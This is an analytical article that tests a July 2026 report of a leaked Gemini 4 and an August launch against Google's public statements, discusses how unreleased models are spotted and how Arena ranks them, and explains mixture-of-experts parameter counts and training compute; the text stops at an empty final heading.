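# The July 2026 report of a Gemini 4 leak and an August launch

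## What the report said and what Google had confirmed

On 29 July 2026 the technology news site Geeky Gadgets published Julian Horsey's article *Leaked Gemini 4 Launch Targets August 2026 to Rival ChatGPT*. The article described Gemini 4, then Google's next flagship AI model, as a system with trillions of parameters that was already in testing, would compete with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and could launch in August. Horsey (2026) credited the YouTube channel World of AI. Google did not release Gemini 4 in August. It announced the first Gemini 4 model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September and made it generally available on 13 October.

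It is fairer to judge the article by what an outsider could have known on the day than by hindsight. By 29 July, Google had talked about Gemini 4 in public twice, in a blog post on 21 July and on an earnings call on 22 July. Both statements were short, and most of the article goes well beyond them.

### Gemini, and how a model gets made

Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, develops Gemini. The name refers to both a line of models and the chat app that runs on them. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, said in his *Q2 2026 earnings call* remarks (2026) that the app had 950 million monthly users.

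Gemini models come in tiers. Pro is large, capable and expensive, Flash is smaller, faster and cheaper, and Flash-Lite is cheaper still. Google does not update the tiers' version numbers together. In July 2026 the newest Flash was 3.6, but 3.5 Pro had not come out, so Google's charts compared 3.6 Flash with 3.1 Pro. Flash did better in every comparison, according to The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models*.

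A model of this kind is essentially a huge collection of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. The model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and Google charges developers by the token. Google's 21 July blog post, *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*, lists 3.6 Flash at $1.50 per million tokens read and $7.50 per million written.

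Training starts with pre-training, usually the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict a vast body of data token by token. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, engineers train it to follow instructions, write working code, operate software and refuse dangerous requests. Post-training can fix many weaknesses, but the base model limits what it can achieve, and a company that keeps hitting the same limit may decide to start again with a bigger base model. The company also has to run safety tests and trials with selected customers before a release.

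So a company that has only just started pre-training still has most of this work ahead of it.

### The claims of 29 July

Horsey wrote that Gemini 4 had a "multi-trillion parameter architecture" but gave no exact figure. Horsey also described "Selective Activation", a mechanism that would allocate computing power as the model answers, to avoid waste. That sounds like mixture of experts, a common design in which only part of the model processes each token. The model would accept text, images and "potentially" audio or video.

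According to the article, the new model was being tested in the Gemini app and on Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In these tests, it could reportedly generate realistic 3D environments and was good at SVG, a format that describes a picture through written instructions for lines and shapes, so a language model can draw by writing code. Its creative output had reportedly improved, but its reasoning still needed work to match GPT-5.5. Horsey also named Claude Fable 5, from the AI company Anthropic, as a rival, and listed the enormous computing demands of training as a remaining difficulty.

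Horsey also described the development of Gemini 3.5 Pro, which he called the predecessor of Gemini 4. He wrote that Google had planned to release it in June 2026 but missed the date after switching to a different base model, "Rev 25", in the middle of the project. Early tests of the reworked version went badly, and later ones went better. By late July, according to Horsey, Google was using 3.5 Pro to test features it wanted in Gemini 4.

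The article is inconsistent about the launch date. The headline gives August, and the description that the page supplies to search engines and social networks mentions a "rumored August release window", so someone who saw only the link would have expected the model within five weeks. In the summary points near the top of the article, however, Horsey wrote only of an "anticipated release in 2026", which could mean any time in the next five months. The opening paragraph uses "upcoming" and gives no month. The passages on 3.5 Pro, the competition and the features of Gemini 4 don't give a launch month for it either.

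The page is also inconsistent about the origin of the news, with "Leaked" in the headline and "Rumors" in the browser tab title.

Geeky Gadgets had also recently been wrong about a Gemini date. An earlier article linked from the page is headlined "Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro to July 17 to Upgrade Math", but twelve days after that date, 3.5 Pro was still not out. Another article in the same list suggested that a stopgap Gemini 3.6 Flash might appear during the delay, and Google did release 3.6 Flash on 21 July.

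### What Google had said

Google's post of 21 July mainly announced three smaller models: 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber, a security model that Google reserved for governments and trusted partners. Google discussed Gemini 4 in two sentences, writing, "We have started our most ambitious pre-training run yet, for Gemini 4". It gave no size, date or list of features for the new model. Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* gave the same account that day, with 3.5 Pro in testing and Gemini 4 in pre-training.

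Pichai repeated the sentence almost word for word in his prepared remarks to investors the next day, and he went a little further when analysts questioned him. 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) collected his answers on 26 July, and Mark Haranas (2026) quoted them in *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* on 28 July, the day before the Geeky Gadgets article.

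On model size, Pichai answered, "For the next generation of frontier, you're going to need much larger base models." ("Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models at a given moment.) He said that Google was now training Gemini 4 and that it would need to be a larger base model to compete at that level. He did not say how much larger, or larger than what. 9to5Google called this the closest Google had come to specifics all week. His answer is consistent with a multi-trillion-parameter model, but also with many other sizes, because Google had not published the size of the models it was comparing with.

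Pichai said that Google wanted to match "where the frontier will be when Gemini 4 comes out", without naming a rival model. That aim is harder than the one in the article, since the frontier would presumably have moved past GPT-5.5 by then. It had already done so earlier in July, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6.

"There are areas where we have acknowledged we need to improve", Pichai said, and gave coding and agentic coding as the example. In agentic coding, a model carries out a programming job over many steps by itself, running and fixing its own work. Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*, found the admission unusually candid for Google. The admission matched Arena's text leaderboard, where Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked first in mathematics and 31st in coding in late May, according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*. In the Geeky Gadgets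 article, Horsey reported a different weakness, poor reasoning in Gemini 4, whereas Pichai was talking about coding in the models Google already had.

Pichai told investors that Google would release new models faster, "almost at a monthly cadence", while it worked on Gemini 4. He tied this pace to further versions of Flash and gave no launch date for Gemini 4. A listener could easily have assumed the monthly pace applied to Gemini 4 too and expected it within a month or so.

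None of this strictly ruled out August. Google said "We have started" without saying when, so the run might already have been weeks old. But to launch in August, Google would have had to finish its most ambitious pre-training run, then post-train, test and release the model, within about six weeks of announcing that the run had started. Based on the same official statements and the timing of past releases, 9to5Google expected Gemini 4 in November or December.

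The report also differs from Google's statements on testing. Google discussed testing in July, but the unreleased model it named was 3.5 Pro. It did not mention in either statement anyone outside the company trying Gemini 4.

### The model that did not arrive

Much of the interest in Gemini 4 that summer came from the absence of Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google had introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash in May at I/O, its yearly developer conference, and said it was already using the Pro version internally. Engadget's *Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash rivals 'large flagship models'* quoted the company as saying "we look forward to rolling it out next month", but Google had not released it by the end of June.

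On 16 July Bloomberg News reported that the model was months behind schedule while Google worked to improve its abilities, especially in coding. Reuters relayed the story the same day in *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* (2026). "Months" presumably refers to an internal plan, because Google's public deadline had passed only about two weeks earlier. Bloomberg also reported that Google had updated Gemini's training data in late June to fix the problem, but the results had fallen short of expectations. Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 3%. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that the company was testing 3.5 Pro, an upgraded Flash model and other models with partners, and that it was "productively engaged with the U.S. government". The remark about the government may refer to substantive discussions, since OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only the week before, after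 a delay that followed government requests over national security.

The explanations for the model's delay are still unofficial. Bloomberg pointed to coding, which Matt Southern (2026), in *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports*, described as only part of the cause. Half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees told Axios that poor morale was contributing to the delays (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026). The "Rev 25" explanation in the Geeky Gadgets article could be a garbled version of the change in training data, a separate event, or wrong. Google's statements of 21 and 22 July contain nothing about it.

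Google's statements about the future of 3.5 Pro were consistent. In its 21 July post, the company said the model was in testing with partners and that it planned to make it broadly available "as soon as it's ready", which it hoped would be "soon". On 22 July Pichai said the model was "currently in testing". Google no longer mentioned June and gave no new month, but it had not withdrawn the model.

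People outside Google began to conclude that it had dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro. The Decoder, in *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger base models*, inferred only that 3.5 Pro was apparently not part of the monthly release plan. Geeky Gadgets went much further two days before the story about an August launch. Its article *Google Reportedly Pivots to Gemini 4 Over Gemini 3.5 Pro Flaws* (Horsey, 2026) cited a channel called Universe of AI and said Google might skip the model altogether. On 29 July, Geeky Gadgets cited World of AI, a different channel with a confusingly similar name, and reported that the model was improving and was useful as a test bed.

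On 7 August, Horsey published *Google Confirms Gemini 4 Will Replace the Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), which again drew on Universe of AI. Its first sentence says that Google DeepMind had confirmed it was developing Gemini 4. Google had said so two weeks earlier, but that did not confirm that Gemini 4 would replace Gemini 3.5 Pro. The article also reported that Demis Hassabis was becoming DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over research and the development of Gemini. Three days later, *Google Reportedly Cancels Gemini 3.5 Pro for Gemini 4 Pivot* (Horsey, 2026) referred to "Google's decision to cancel" the model as fact, although the headline has "Reportedly" and the page description has "Rumored". The article again relied on Universe of AI and cited no statement from Google.

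The better evidence came in September. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google's website still listed 3.5 Pro as "coming soon" on 3 September. It also cited a Wall Street Journal report that Google had discarded internal candidates for the model because they did not improve enough on Flash. If the Journal was right, both stories were partly true, because Google was discarding versions of 3.5 Pro but never announced that it had given up on the model. That would also explain why attention inside the company moved to a larger base model, since a Pro model that barely beats Flash is hard to sell at a higher price.

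Geeky Gadgets later backed away from its July report. On 24 August, Horsey (2026) wrote in *Gemini 4 Could Feature a 10-Million-Token Context Window* that details of Gemini 4's architecture "remain undisclosed", and treated the start of pre-training as the confirmed fact. The figure in that title, for the amount of text the model can take into account at once, was also speculation. Google had announced nothing between July and late August that would explain the change. Each article probably follows whichever video it summarises. If so, the multi-trillion figure of 29 July is one YouTube channel's claim. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) lists Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Transcribe among that month's launches.

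Side by side, the claims of 29 July and the official record on that day look like this:

| Claim in the Geeky Gadgets article | What Google had confirmed by 29 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google is developing Gemini 4 | Yes. Pre-training had started, according to the post of 21 July |
| It has a multi-trillion-parameter design | No figure. Pichai said that the next generation needs "much larger base models" |
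| It uses "Selective Activation" | Nothing about the design |
| It handles text and images, and potentially audio or video | Nothing about what Gemini 4 would take in |
| Testing is under way in the Gemini app and on Arena | Nothing about outside testing of Gemini 4. Google said that partners were testing 3.5 Pro |
| It does well at 3D scenes and vector graphics, less well at reasoning | No results, only excitement about progress. Pichai named coding as the weakness of Google's existing models |
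| Its rivals are GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 | No rival named. The aim was to match the frontier at the time of release |
| It launches in August (headline and description) or in 2026 (summary points) | No date |
| Google planned 3.5 Pro for June and missed the date | Yes as to the plan, which Google had announced in May. By 21 July the wording was "as soon as it's ready" |
| A switch to the "Rev 25" base model caused the delay | Nothing about such a switch |
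| 3.5 Pro serves as a test bed for Gemini 4 | No. Google described work on the next generation as running "in parallel" |

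## Whether there was a leak, and which model was being tested

The Geeky Gadgets page of 29 July used "leaked" and "rumors" interchangeably. Leaks and rumors are different kinds of evidence, and how far to trust the article depends on which kind it is based on.

A leak is non-public information from inside a company that reaches the public without the company's approval, such as an internal schedule that an employee shows to a reporter. A rumour is a claim in circulation whose original source nobody can identify or check. Rumours can start as leaks or as guesses, and the wording rarely shows which. An inference is a conclusion that an outsider draws from public evidence. 9to5Google's estimate of a launch in November or December was an inference, so anyone could check the reasoning and disagree with it.

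Official statements are the easiest to recognise because their source is clear. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the first Gemini 4 model in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a post on Google's blog, describing it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon". A company can still be wrong about its own plans, as Google was about releasing Gemini 3.5 Pro in June.

The missed August date doesn't settle whether there was a leak. If someone at Google passed on an internal target of August that was accurate at the time, that was a leak, even though the model missed the date. Settling the question requires a traceable source for the claims.

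### Tracing the claims back

Horsey's only named source is World of AI, a video channel outside Google, and he embeds one video. He does not explain how the channel got its information, and he cites no internal document or Google employee, named or unnamed. The picture at the top of the page shows a 3D environment, and the site's label for it mentions artificial intelligence in general but no specific model.

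Two of the claims repeat official statements that Google was developing Gemini 4 and had planned 3.5 Pro for June. Anyone who followed the industry could have inferred a few others. Earlier Gemini models already worked with text, images, audio and video, so the next one was very likely to as well, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 were obvious rivals to name.

Nobody can work out a model's parameter count from its answers. Price and speed give rough hints about the size of a released model, but an unreleased one has no price, and its speed in a trial depends on the hardware running it. So "multi-trillion" came either from someone inside Google or from a guess, and Pichai's remark a week earlier about "much larger base models" had made it an easy guess. "Selective Activation" and the August date could also have come from an insider or been made up. All three claims are rumours because there is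 no way to trace them beyond the video.

On the evidence that Horsey gives, "Rev 25", the base model to which Google had supposedly switched in the middle of developing 3.5 Pro, is still a rumour. Of the claims in the report, it looks most like a leak, because engineers use such labels among themselves and an outsider could not work one out from a model's behaviour. The story had also been around for a while, since the web address of Geeky Gadgets' earlier article about a 17 July launch includes "scraps base model". But a precise detail is easy to invent, and another article on the same site is not a second source. Axios' report on low morale at DeepMind fits the definition of a leak much better, because its reporters had several insiders' accounts to compare.

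The remaining claims, about testing, combine an observation with an inference. Somebody presumably entered prompts and looked at the output, then inferred that the model was Gemini 4. The article doesn't separate the two and states flatly that Gemini 4 "excels" at vector graphics. It gives no date, no prompts and no name or alias for the entry on Arena, so another user could not have looked for the same model.

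### How outsiders see an unreleased model

Outsiders could still have tried an unannounced Google model. This happens fairly often, and in several ways.

Companies test new models in their own apps. They can route a small share of conversations to a new version without telling anyone, or show some users two answers and ask which they prefer. The Gemini app has 950 million monthly users, so a trial that reached one in ten thousand would include 95,000 people, some of whom would post screenshots. A screenshot can prove that an answer or a new button appeared, but it is weak evidence about the model because the app may not show which version produced the answer. Asking the model doesn't help much either, because language models often give the wrong name for themselves, repeating whatever their training data or hidden instructions contain.

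*Gemini's next desktop upgrade could let it handle tasks across your apps* (Keverenge, 2026) is a good example of careful reporting on this kind of trial. The article, published on the site Android Authority, described a new Tasks mode that some users were starting to receive in the desktop app in September. Keverenge credited TestingCatalog, a site that specialises in unreleased AI features, and told readers that Android Authority did not have access to the mode. The July article says what is new, but not who saw it or how far the writer could check it.

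App code is another source, because developers often ship apps with unfinished features switched off, and anyone who opens the files can read the labels. In April, TestingCatalog's *Google tests Live Mode with screen sharing for Gemini desktop* used such references to describe a voice mode that would let users share their screen with Gemini. The site thought Google would probably unveil it at its I/O conference on 19 and 20 May. In September, Live was part of the test that Keverenge described. The label was a sound guide to what Google was building, but the code contains no launch date, and a feature can take months to reach users after it appears there.

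Names in code can also change before release. Shortly before I/O, TestingCatalog's *Early look at the next Gemini desktop upgrade* reported that Google's desktop app labelled its video generation "Veo4 Omni". Veo is Google's existing line of video models. The site took the label as a hint that Google was grouping its media tools under a broader "Gemini Omni" name, and by August Horsey was writing about an Omni product family. The "Omni" in the label did point to a new brand, but anyone who took the whole label literally would have expected a product called Veo 4 Omni.

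Billing entries can also reveal a model early. A company has to add a model to a price list or billing menu before charging for it, and that list sometimes becomes visible before the announcement. Such an entry is better evidence of a coming product than a line of app code, because companies rarely set up charges for something they don't mean to sell. It usually appears late, so it gives little warning. It can also be a placeholder, and it isn't evidence of the model's quality.

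Staff hints are the weakest evidence. An employee who posts a joke or a picture of a gemstone before a launch may be signalling something, but followers have to guess what. The company may well approve of the post, in which case it is marketing. Reporting with inside sources is the strongest evidence, because a reporter who knows the sources can ask how they know and can ask the company for a response, as Reuters did in July when it relayed the Bloomberg story on 3.5 Pro. Its main weaknesses are that readers have to trust the reporter's judgement of people they can't identify, and that an inside source may know only one team's view of a project or have a reason to complain about it.

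### How Arena tests models without naming them

The July article names Arena, a site that researchers have studied in some detail. A visitor types a request, the site sends it to two unnamed models, and the visitor votes for one of the answers or declares a tie. After the vote, the site shows the ordinary name of a released model but only an alias for a model being tested privately.

From the votes, Arena calculates a score for each model with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from the results of pairs. It is better than counting wins, because a win against a strong opponent should count for more, and because not every model meets every other. On the chess-style scale that Arena uses, the chance that model A beats model B is

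1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 38 points about 55%. Telling a 55% winner from a coin flip with reasonable confidence takes more than 300 votes, and a video-maker trying out an unnamed model probably has a few dozen answers at most. That is enough to show big differences, but not to support a verdict that a model has "progressed" in creative work while still trailing GPT-5.5 in reasoning.

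In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the site, then called Chatbot Arena. They used data on two million of these contests, which Arena calls battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 battles directly from the site between January and March 2025 to find the private entries.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that a few large developers were testing many unreleased versions at once. Meta had 27 private models on Arena in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten on the main site over the three months studied. One was a version of Gemma 3, Google's openly downloadable model, and nearly all the rest were versions of Gemini. The paper found no private models from academic laboratories. Arena did not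 require developers to publish the results or ever reveal what the entries were, and a version that reached the public leaderboard was not guaranteed to match the one customers could use.

Most of the paper is about how this affects the rankings. A model's measured score is its real strength plus some luck in which opponents it faced and who voted. If a developer enters N versions and publishes only the best score, it will tend to pick a version that was lucky as well as good. In the paper's notation, where β̂ is a measured score, the expected value of the highest of β̂₁ to β̂_N is greater than that of any single one, as long as N is at least 2 and the scores vary at all. The ranking method assumes an unbiased sample of results, and publishing only the best score breaks that assumption.

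How much this helps in practice is less certain. Singh and colleagues report the result of their simulation inconsistently, with ten versions raising the best score by about 100 points in one place and twenty versions raising it by about 50 in another. More versions can't give a smaller gain under the same conditions, so the trial they ran on the real site is safer to rely on. They entered a small image-reading model called Aya-Vision-8B twice, without telling Arena that the two entries were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. When they entered two different versions of a larger Aya model, the scores were 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The margins of error were around 20 points or more each way, so both gaps could be mostly chance. That hardly affects their argument, because a developer who is free to publish the higher score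 gains from chance too.

Singh and colleagues were not neutral. Several worked at Cohere, which builds models that compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of their own models was appearing in fewer battles than its commercial rivals. They disclose this in the paper. Arena's operators rejected the charge of unfairness when the paper came out, arguing that any developer could submit more models and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public could not use. The first point is a fair answer if every developer knew about the option, which Singh and colleagues doubt. Neither point addresses the statistical problem, which arises whenever anyone picks the best of several scores, even if everyone else can do the same.

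The number of entries is the most useful finding for identifying a mystery model. On 14 November 2024 an experimental Gemini reached the top of the leaderboard. OpenAI overtook it on the 20th, and a different experimental Gemini took the lead on the 21st. Singh and colleagues think it unlikely that Google could have done this without testing several versions in parallel. An unfamiliar Google model on Arena could therefore have been any of several, most of which would never have become a product under any name. Visitors also met these models often, since on some days a single Google model took part in as many as 34% of all battles.

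Companies have more than one reason to enter a model on Arena, which makes the sightings harder to interpret. Near the end of development, a company usually has several candidate checkpoints (versions saved during or after training), each better at some things than others, and Arena votes can help it choose. Entries also bring in data that is useful for training. When Cohere's researchers ran three versions instead of one, the share of Arena's prompts that they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In another experiment, they trained a model on a mixture in which 70% of the examples came from Arena, and its win rate on a test set built from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A company might therefore keep a model on Arena for the votes and data without planning to launch it.

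An entry's disappearance from Arena is also poor evidence that a launch is near, because the audit found that Arena had reduced 205 of the 243 public models to almost no battles without announcing it. Arena may have changed its practices since the spring of 2025, and the paper cannot show how many Google models were on the site in July 2026. Still, Google was able to test models there and regularly did, so the article's claim of testing on Arena is somewhat believable, but the name it gave the model is doubtful.

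An Arena sighting also may not count as a leak. A company that enters a model has agreed to let strangers see its answers and has held back only the name. A visitor who guesses the name from the style of the answers has not leaked anything. A leak would require someone inside Google or Arena to confirm the guess without permission.

### Which model was on test in July

Google announced on 21 July that it had started pre-training Gemini 4. Eight days later, Geeky Gadgets reported that Gemini 4 was being tested in two places. Both can be true only if the testers were using a very early version of the model, and otherwise they were using something else.

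Gemini 3.5 Pro is the obvious candidate. Google had confirmed that partners were testing it, and it was at the stage when companies tend to choose between candidate checkpoints on Arena. The July article also contains some evidence for this. According to Horsey, early tests of 3.5 Pro had shown weaknesses in reasoning and creative output, and later updates improved it. A few paragraphs later, he describes Gemini 4 as improved in creative output but still weak in reasoning. He could easily be describing the same model at different times. He also wrote that 3.5 Pro was serving as a test bed for Gemini 4. If so, a report that Gemini 4 features were being tested could easily have been mistaken for a report that Gemini 4 itself was being tested as the news passed from a tester to a video to an article.

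It may also have been a Flash model. Partners were testing other Google models besides 3.5 Pro that month, and 3.7 Flash came out in August. A version of 3.7 Flash was probably being tested on 29 July, and to Arena visitors it would have looked like an unknown Google model that was better than the public ones in some respects but not others. This could also explain the reported August date, if someone heard that a new Gemini was coming that month and wrongly assumed it was Gemini 4. No source connects the July tests with 3.7 Flash, so this is conjecture, but it requires fewer unusual events than a public trial of Gemini 4.

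An early Gemini 4 checkpoint is less plausible but possible. Google had not said when pre-training began, and later events make an early start more likely than it seemed at the time. Google announced Argon 71 days after the blog post of 21 July. If Argon came from the training run announced in July, Google finished pre-training and did all the post-training and safety testing in those ten weeks. That would have been easier if the run was already well advanced on 21 July, in which case a usable checkpoint could have existed by 29 July. Engineers can give an unfinished base model a short round of post-training to check its progress, so a model can answer a prompt or draw a pelican before it is complete.

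Even if Google had such a checkpoint, it had reasons not to show it to the public. Testing a half-trained model on Arena would teach Google little that it could not learn in private, and would risk giving a poor first impression of its most important product. Running a much larger model for the public is also expensive. The July tests also don't fit the description of the finished model well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026) promoted Argon for its reasoning and agentic coding, while the July testers reportedly found reasoning to be the weak spot. I would not give that contrast much weight, because a model can improve a lot in post-training.

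The best evidence for an early Gemini 4 is a September paper on Cogentic, a system built by researchers at Google in which many copies of a model work together on research problems. The work reportedly used an early version of Gemini 4 Argon. If so, people inside Google had a version good enough for research mathematics some time before the paper appeared, and since the runs and the writing would have taken a while, that could have been in August or even July. But the paper can't establish that this version existed on 29 July, and Google's own researchers would have had access long before any visitor to Arena.

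Later work with Cogentic shows how wide that gap between insiders and outsiders can be. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) described six papers that Google posted on 25 November, including one with a faster proven method for factoring whole numbers into primes, and identified the underlying model only as Gemini 4. Ten days later, *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (新智元, 2026) reported in Chinese on two further papers totalling 261 pages. In the longer one, Cogentic and a second system, Aletheia2, proved a case of a 1984 number theory conjecture by Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra. Cogentic also wrote the main theorems of both papers in a form that the proof-checking program Lean could verify. According to 新智元, the systems ran on an unreleased internal version of Gemini 4.

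In December, two months after Argon came out, "Gemini 4" could still mean either a model that anyone could pay for or one that only Google's staff and a visiting mathematician could use. In July the name was even less specific and could have referred to a training run, a checkpoint from that run, a smaller trial model with the same design, or whatever a tester believed the next Gemini would be.

The July results can't be matched to any Google model, released or not, because they came without an alias. An alias lets different people confirm that they are discussing the same entry and later compare its answers with those of the finished product. Geeky Gadgets had covered early tests of Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro in an article whose web address contains the word "cappuccino", presumably a code name.

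The testers were most likely using a checkpoint of 3.5 Pro or an upcoming Flash model. It could have been an early Gemini 4 only if Google was unusually far along and unusually willing to show it. The only source for that claim is a video channel that had good reason to prefer the more exciting name.

### How later sightings turned out

Sightings of Gemini 4 continued after July. Google has now released several models in the family, so it is possible to tell which sightings were accurate.

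On 24 August TestingCatalog reported that Google's desktop app contained mentions of Gemini 4. This was much better evidence than the July article had offered, because the mentions were in Google's own software and other people could look for them. Android Authority separately spotted one of the interface changes in the same report, a "Customize" page where users of Gemini Spark, Google's always-on AI agent, could find skills and apps. That supports TestingCatalog's reading of the app in general, but it isn't evidence about a model. Argon was announced 37 days after TestingCatalog's report.

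The mentions showed at most that Google's app developers had begun to prepare for a model of that name. They did not show whether the model was finished, how large it was, or when it would come out. On the same day, Fraga (2026), in *Gemini 4*, told Brazilian readers that Google had begun training the model and that the launch was still a mystery, and separated what was confirmed from what was rumour. Horsey, also cautious by then, even took the lack of technical detail as a sign that Gemini 4 was at an early stage. This was a poor inference, because companies keep quiet about finished models too.

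By 24 August, Geeky Gadgets had also published an article headlined "Gemini 4 Flash Leaks Show Strong SVG Focus but Weak Logic". The site had reported the same strength and weakness for Gemini 4 in July. Google's new models may have shared that profile. The reports would also look alike if testers kept coming across unnamed Google models, kept giving them the drawing tasks that look best in a video, and attached whichever name was current.

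Sightings of the name Gemini 4 Neon were more accurate. They came just before Google launched a model with that name, so they were right about both the product and the timing, but they were of limited use because Google was about to announce the model anyway. This trade-off is common with traces in software and billing systems, which become more reliable as a launch gets closer because that is when staff put the final names in place.

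The names that circulated in November, including Helium, had led to no product by early December. The next Gemini 4 models, released on 2 December, were two real-time audio models, as TestingCatalog's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026) reported. That article carries the byline of an AI agent and a note that a human editor reviewed it, but it reproduces the posts in which Google DeepMind and Pichai announced the models, so readers can check it against them. Google may still release a model called Helium, or it may have dropped the model or used the name only internally. Someone could also have guessed the name without seeing Google's code, because the earlier names Argon and Neon are noble gases too.

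## What "multi-trillion parameters" means

Taken literally, "multi-trillion" in Horsey's article of 29 July means at least two trillion parameters. An engineer could roughly estimate the model's memory needs from this figure. It is far less useful for judging how capable the model is or how much it costs to train and run, because many large models use less than half of their parameters for any given token.

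A model's total parameter count includes all its parameters, while its active count includes only those it uses to process a single token. The two counts are the same in a dense model but can differ by a factor of ten or more in a mixture of experts. Horsey didn't say which count he meant, although people who quote one number usually mean the total.

### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A language model is a stack of layers. Each token enters as a list of numbers, called a vector, and every layer changes that vector a little. The two main parts of a layer are attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then works on each token's vector separately. The feed-forward networks hold most of a large model's parameters, so they are the natural place to save computation. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller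 ones, called experts, and adds a router that chooses among them.

For each token, the layer goes through these steps:

1. The router multiplies the token's vector x by a grid of learned numbers, which gives one score per expert.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1.
3. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest shares and skips the rest.
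4. Each chosen expert computes its own output, Eᵢ(x).
5. The layer multiplies each output by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results.

In a common version of the design, the output is

y = Σ wᵢ Eᵢ(x), with wᵢ = pᵢ / Σ pⱼ,

where both sums run over the k chosen experts only. The division makes the k weights add up to 1. The word "expert" is a little misleading, because nobody assigns one expert to chemistry and another to French. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, and the resulting division of labour can be hard to describe.

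Google has published exact numbers for one of its models of this kind, Gemma 4 26B A4B. Gemma 4 is a family of openly downloadable models that Google released in April 2026 and, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page, built from the research behind Gemini 3. Despite the name, it is not a small version of Gemini 4. The 26B A4B model has 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active (the "A4B" in its name). Google DeepMind's model card lists 30 layers and 128 experts, of which the router picks eight for each token, plus one "shared" expert that processes every token.

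Each token uses eight of the 128 experts in a layer, or about 6%, but 3.8 billion of the model's 25.2 billion parameters, or 15%, because every token also uses other parts, such as attention and the shared expert. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), a paper on running such models on ordinary processors, describes each expert as three grids of 704 by 2,816 numbers, which is about 5.9 million parameters. With 128 experts in each of 30 layers, the routed experts hold about 22.8 billion parameters, which leaves about 2.4 billion for the parts that every token uses. Eight experts per layer come to 1.4 billion, and adding the 2.4 billion gives 3.8 billion.

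The 120 experts that the router leaves out for a given token are not interchangeable with the eight it selects. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment that altered the routing in this Gemma model and measured the effect on perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Keeping the same eight experts but giving them equal weights raised perplexity by 34%. Using eight random experts instead raised it by 2,436%, to about 25 times the original level.

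### From parameters to computation

Researchers use two rules of thumb to estimate computation from the number of active parameters. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each training token. Two of those six are for running the model, and the other four are for working out how each parameter should change.

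Suppose, purely as an example, that a model has 3 trillion parameters, uses 5% of them per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. It then has 150 billion active parameters, and its training takes

6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^25 operations.

If every parameter were active, the same calculation would give 5.4 × 10^26, twenty times as much. The 5% is a guess, but it is within the range of published models. Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses about 3% of its trillion parameters per token, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder uses 35 billion of 480 billion, or 7%.

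All four of the invented models in this table fit the description "multi-trillion":

| Hypothetical model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations per token in use | Operations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion parameters, 2% active | 40 billion | 15 trillion | 8 × 10^10 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| 3 trillion parameters, 5% active | 150 billion | 30 trillion | 3 × 10^11 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
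| 8 trillion parameters, 15% active | 1.2 trillion | 60 trillion | 2.4 × 10^12 | 4.3 × 10^26 |
| 3 trillion parameters, all active | 3 trillion | 30 trillion | 6 × 10^12 | 5.4 × 10^26 |

The computation needed to train these models varies by a factor of 150. The 8-trillion-parameter model takes less computation to train and run than the dense 3-trillion-parameter model, even though it trains on twice as many tokens.

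Both rules are approximate. They leave out the computation attention uses to compare tokens, which grows with the length of the text. The training rule also describes pre-training best. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, a model writes many trial answers and learns from their scores, and writing them takes additional computation.

### Why the total is a poor guide to cost and ability

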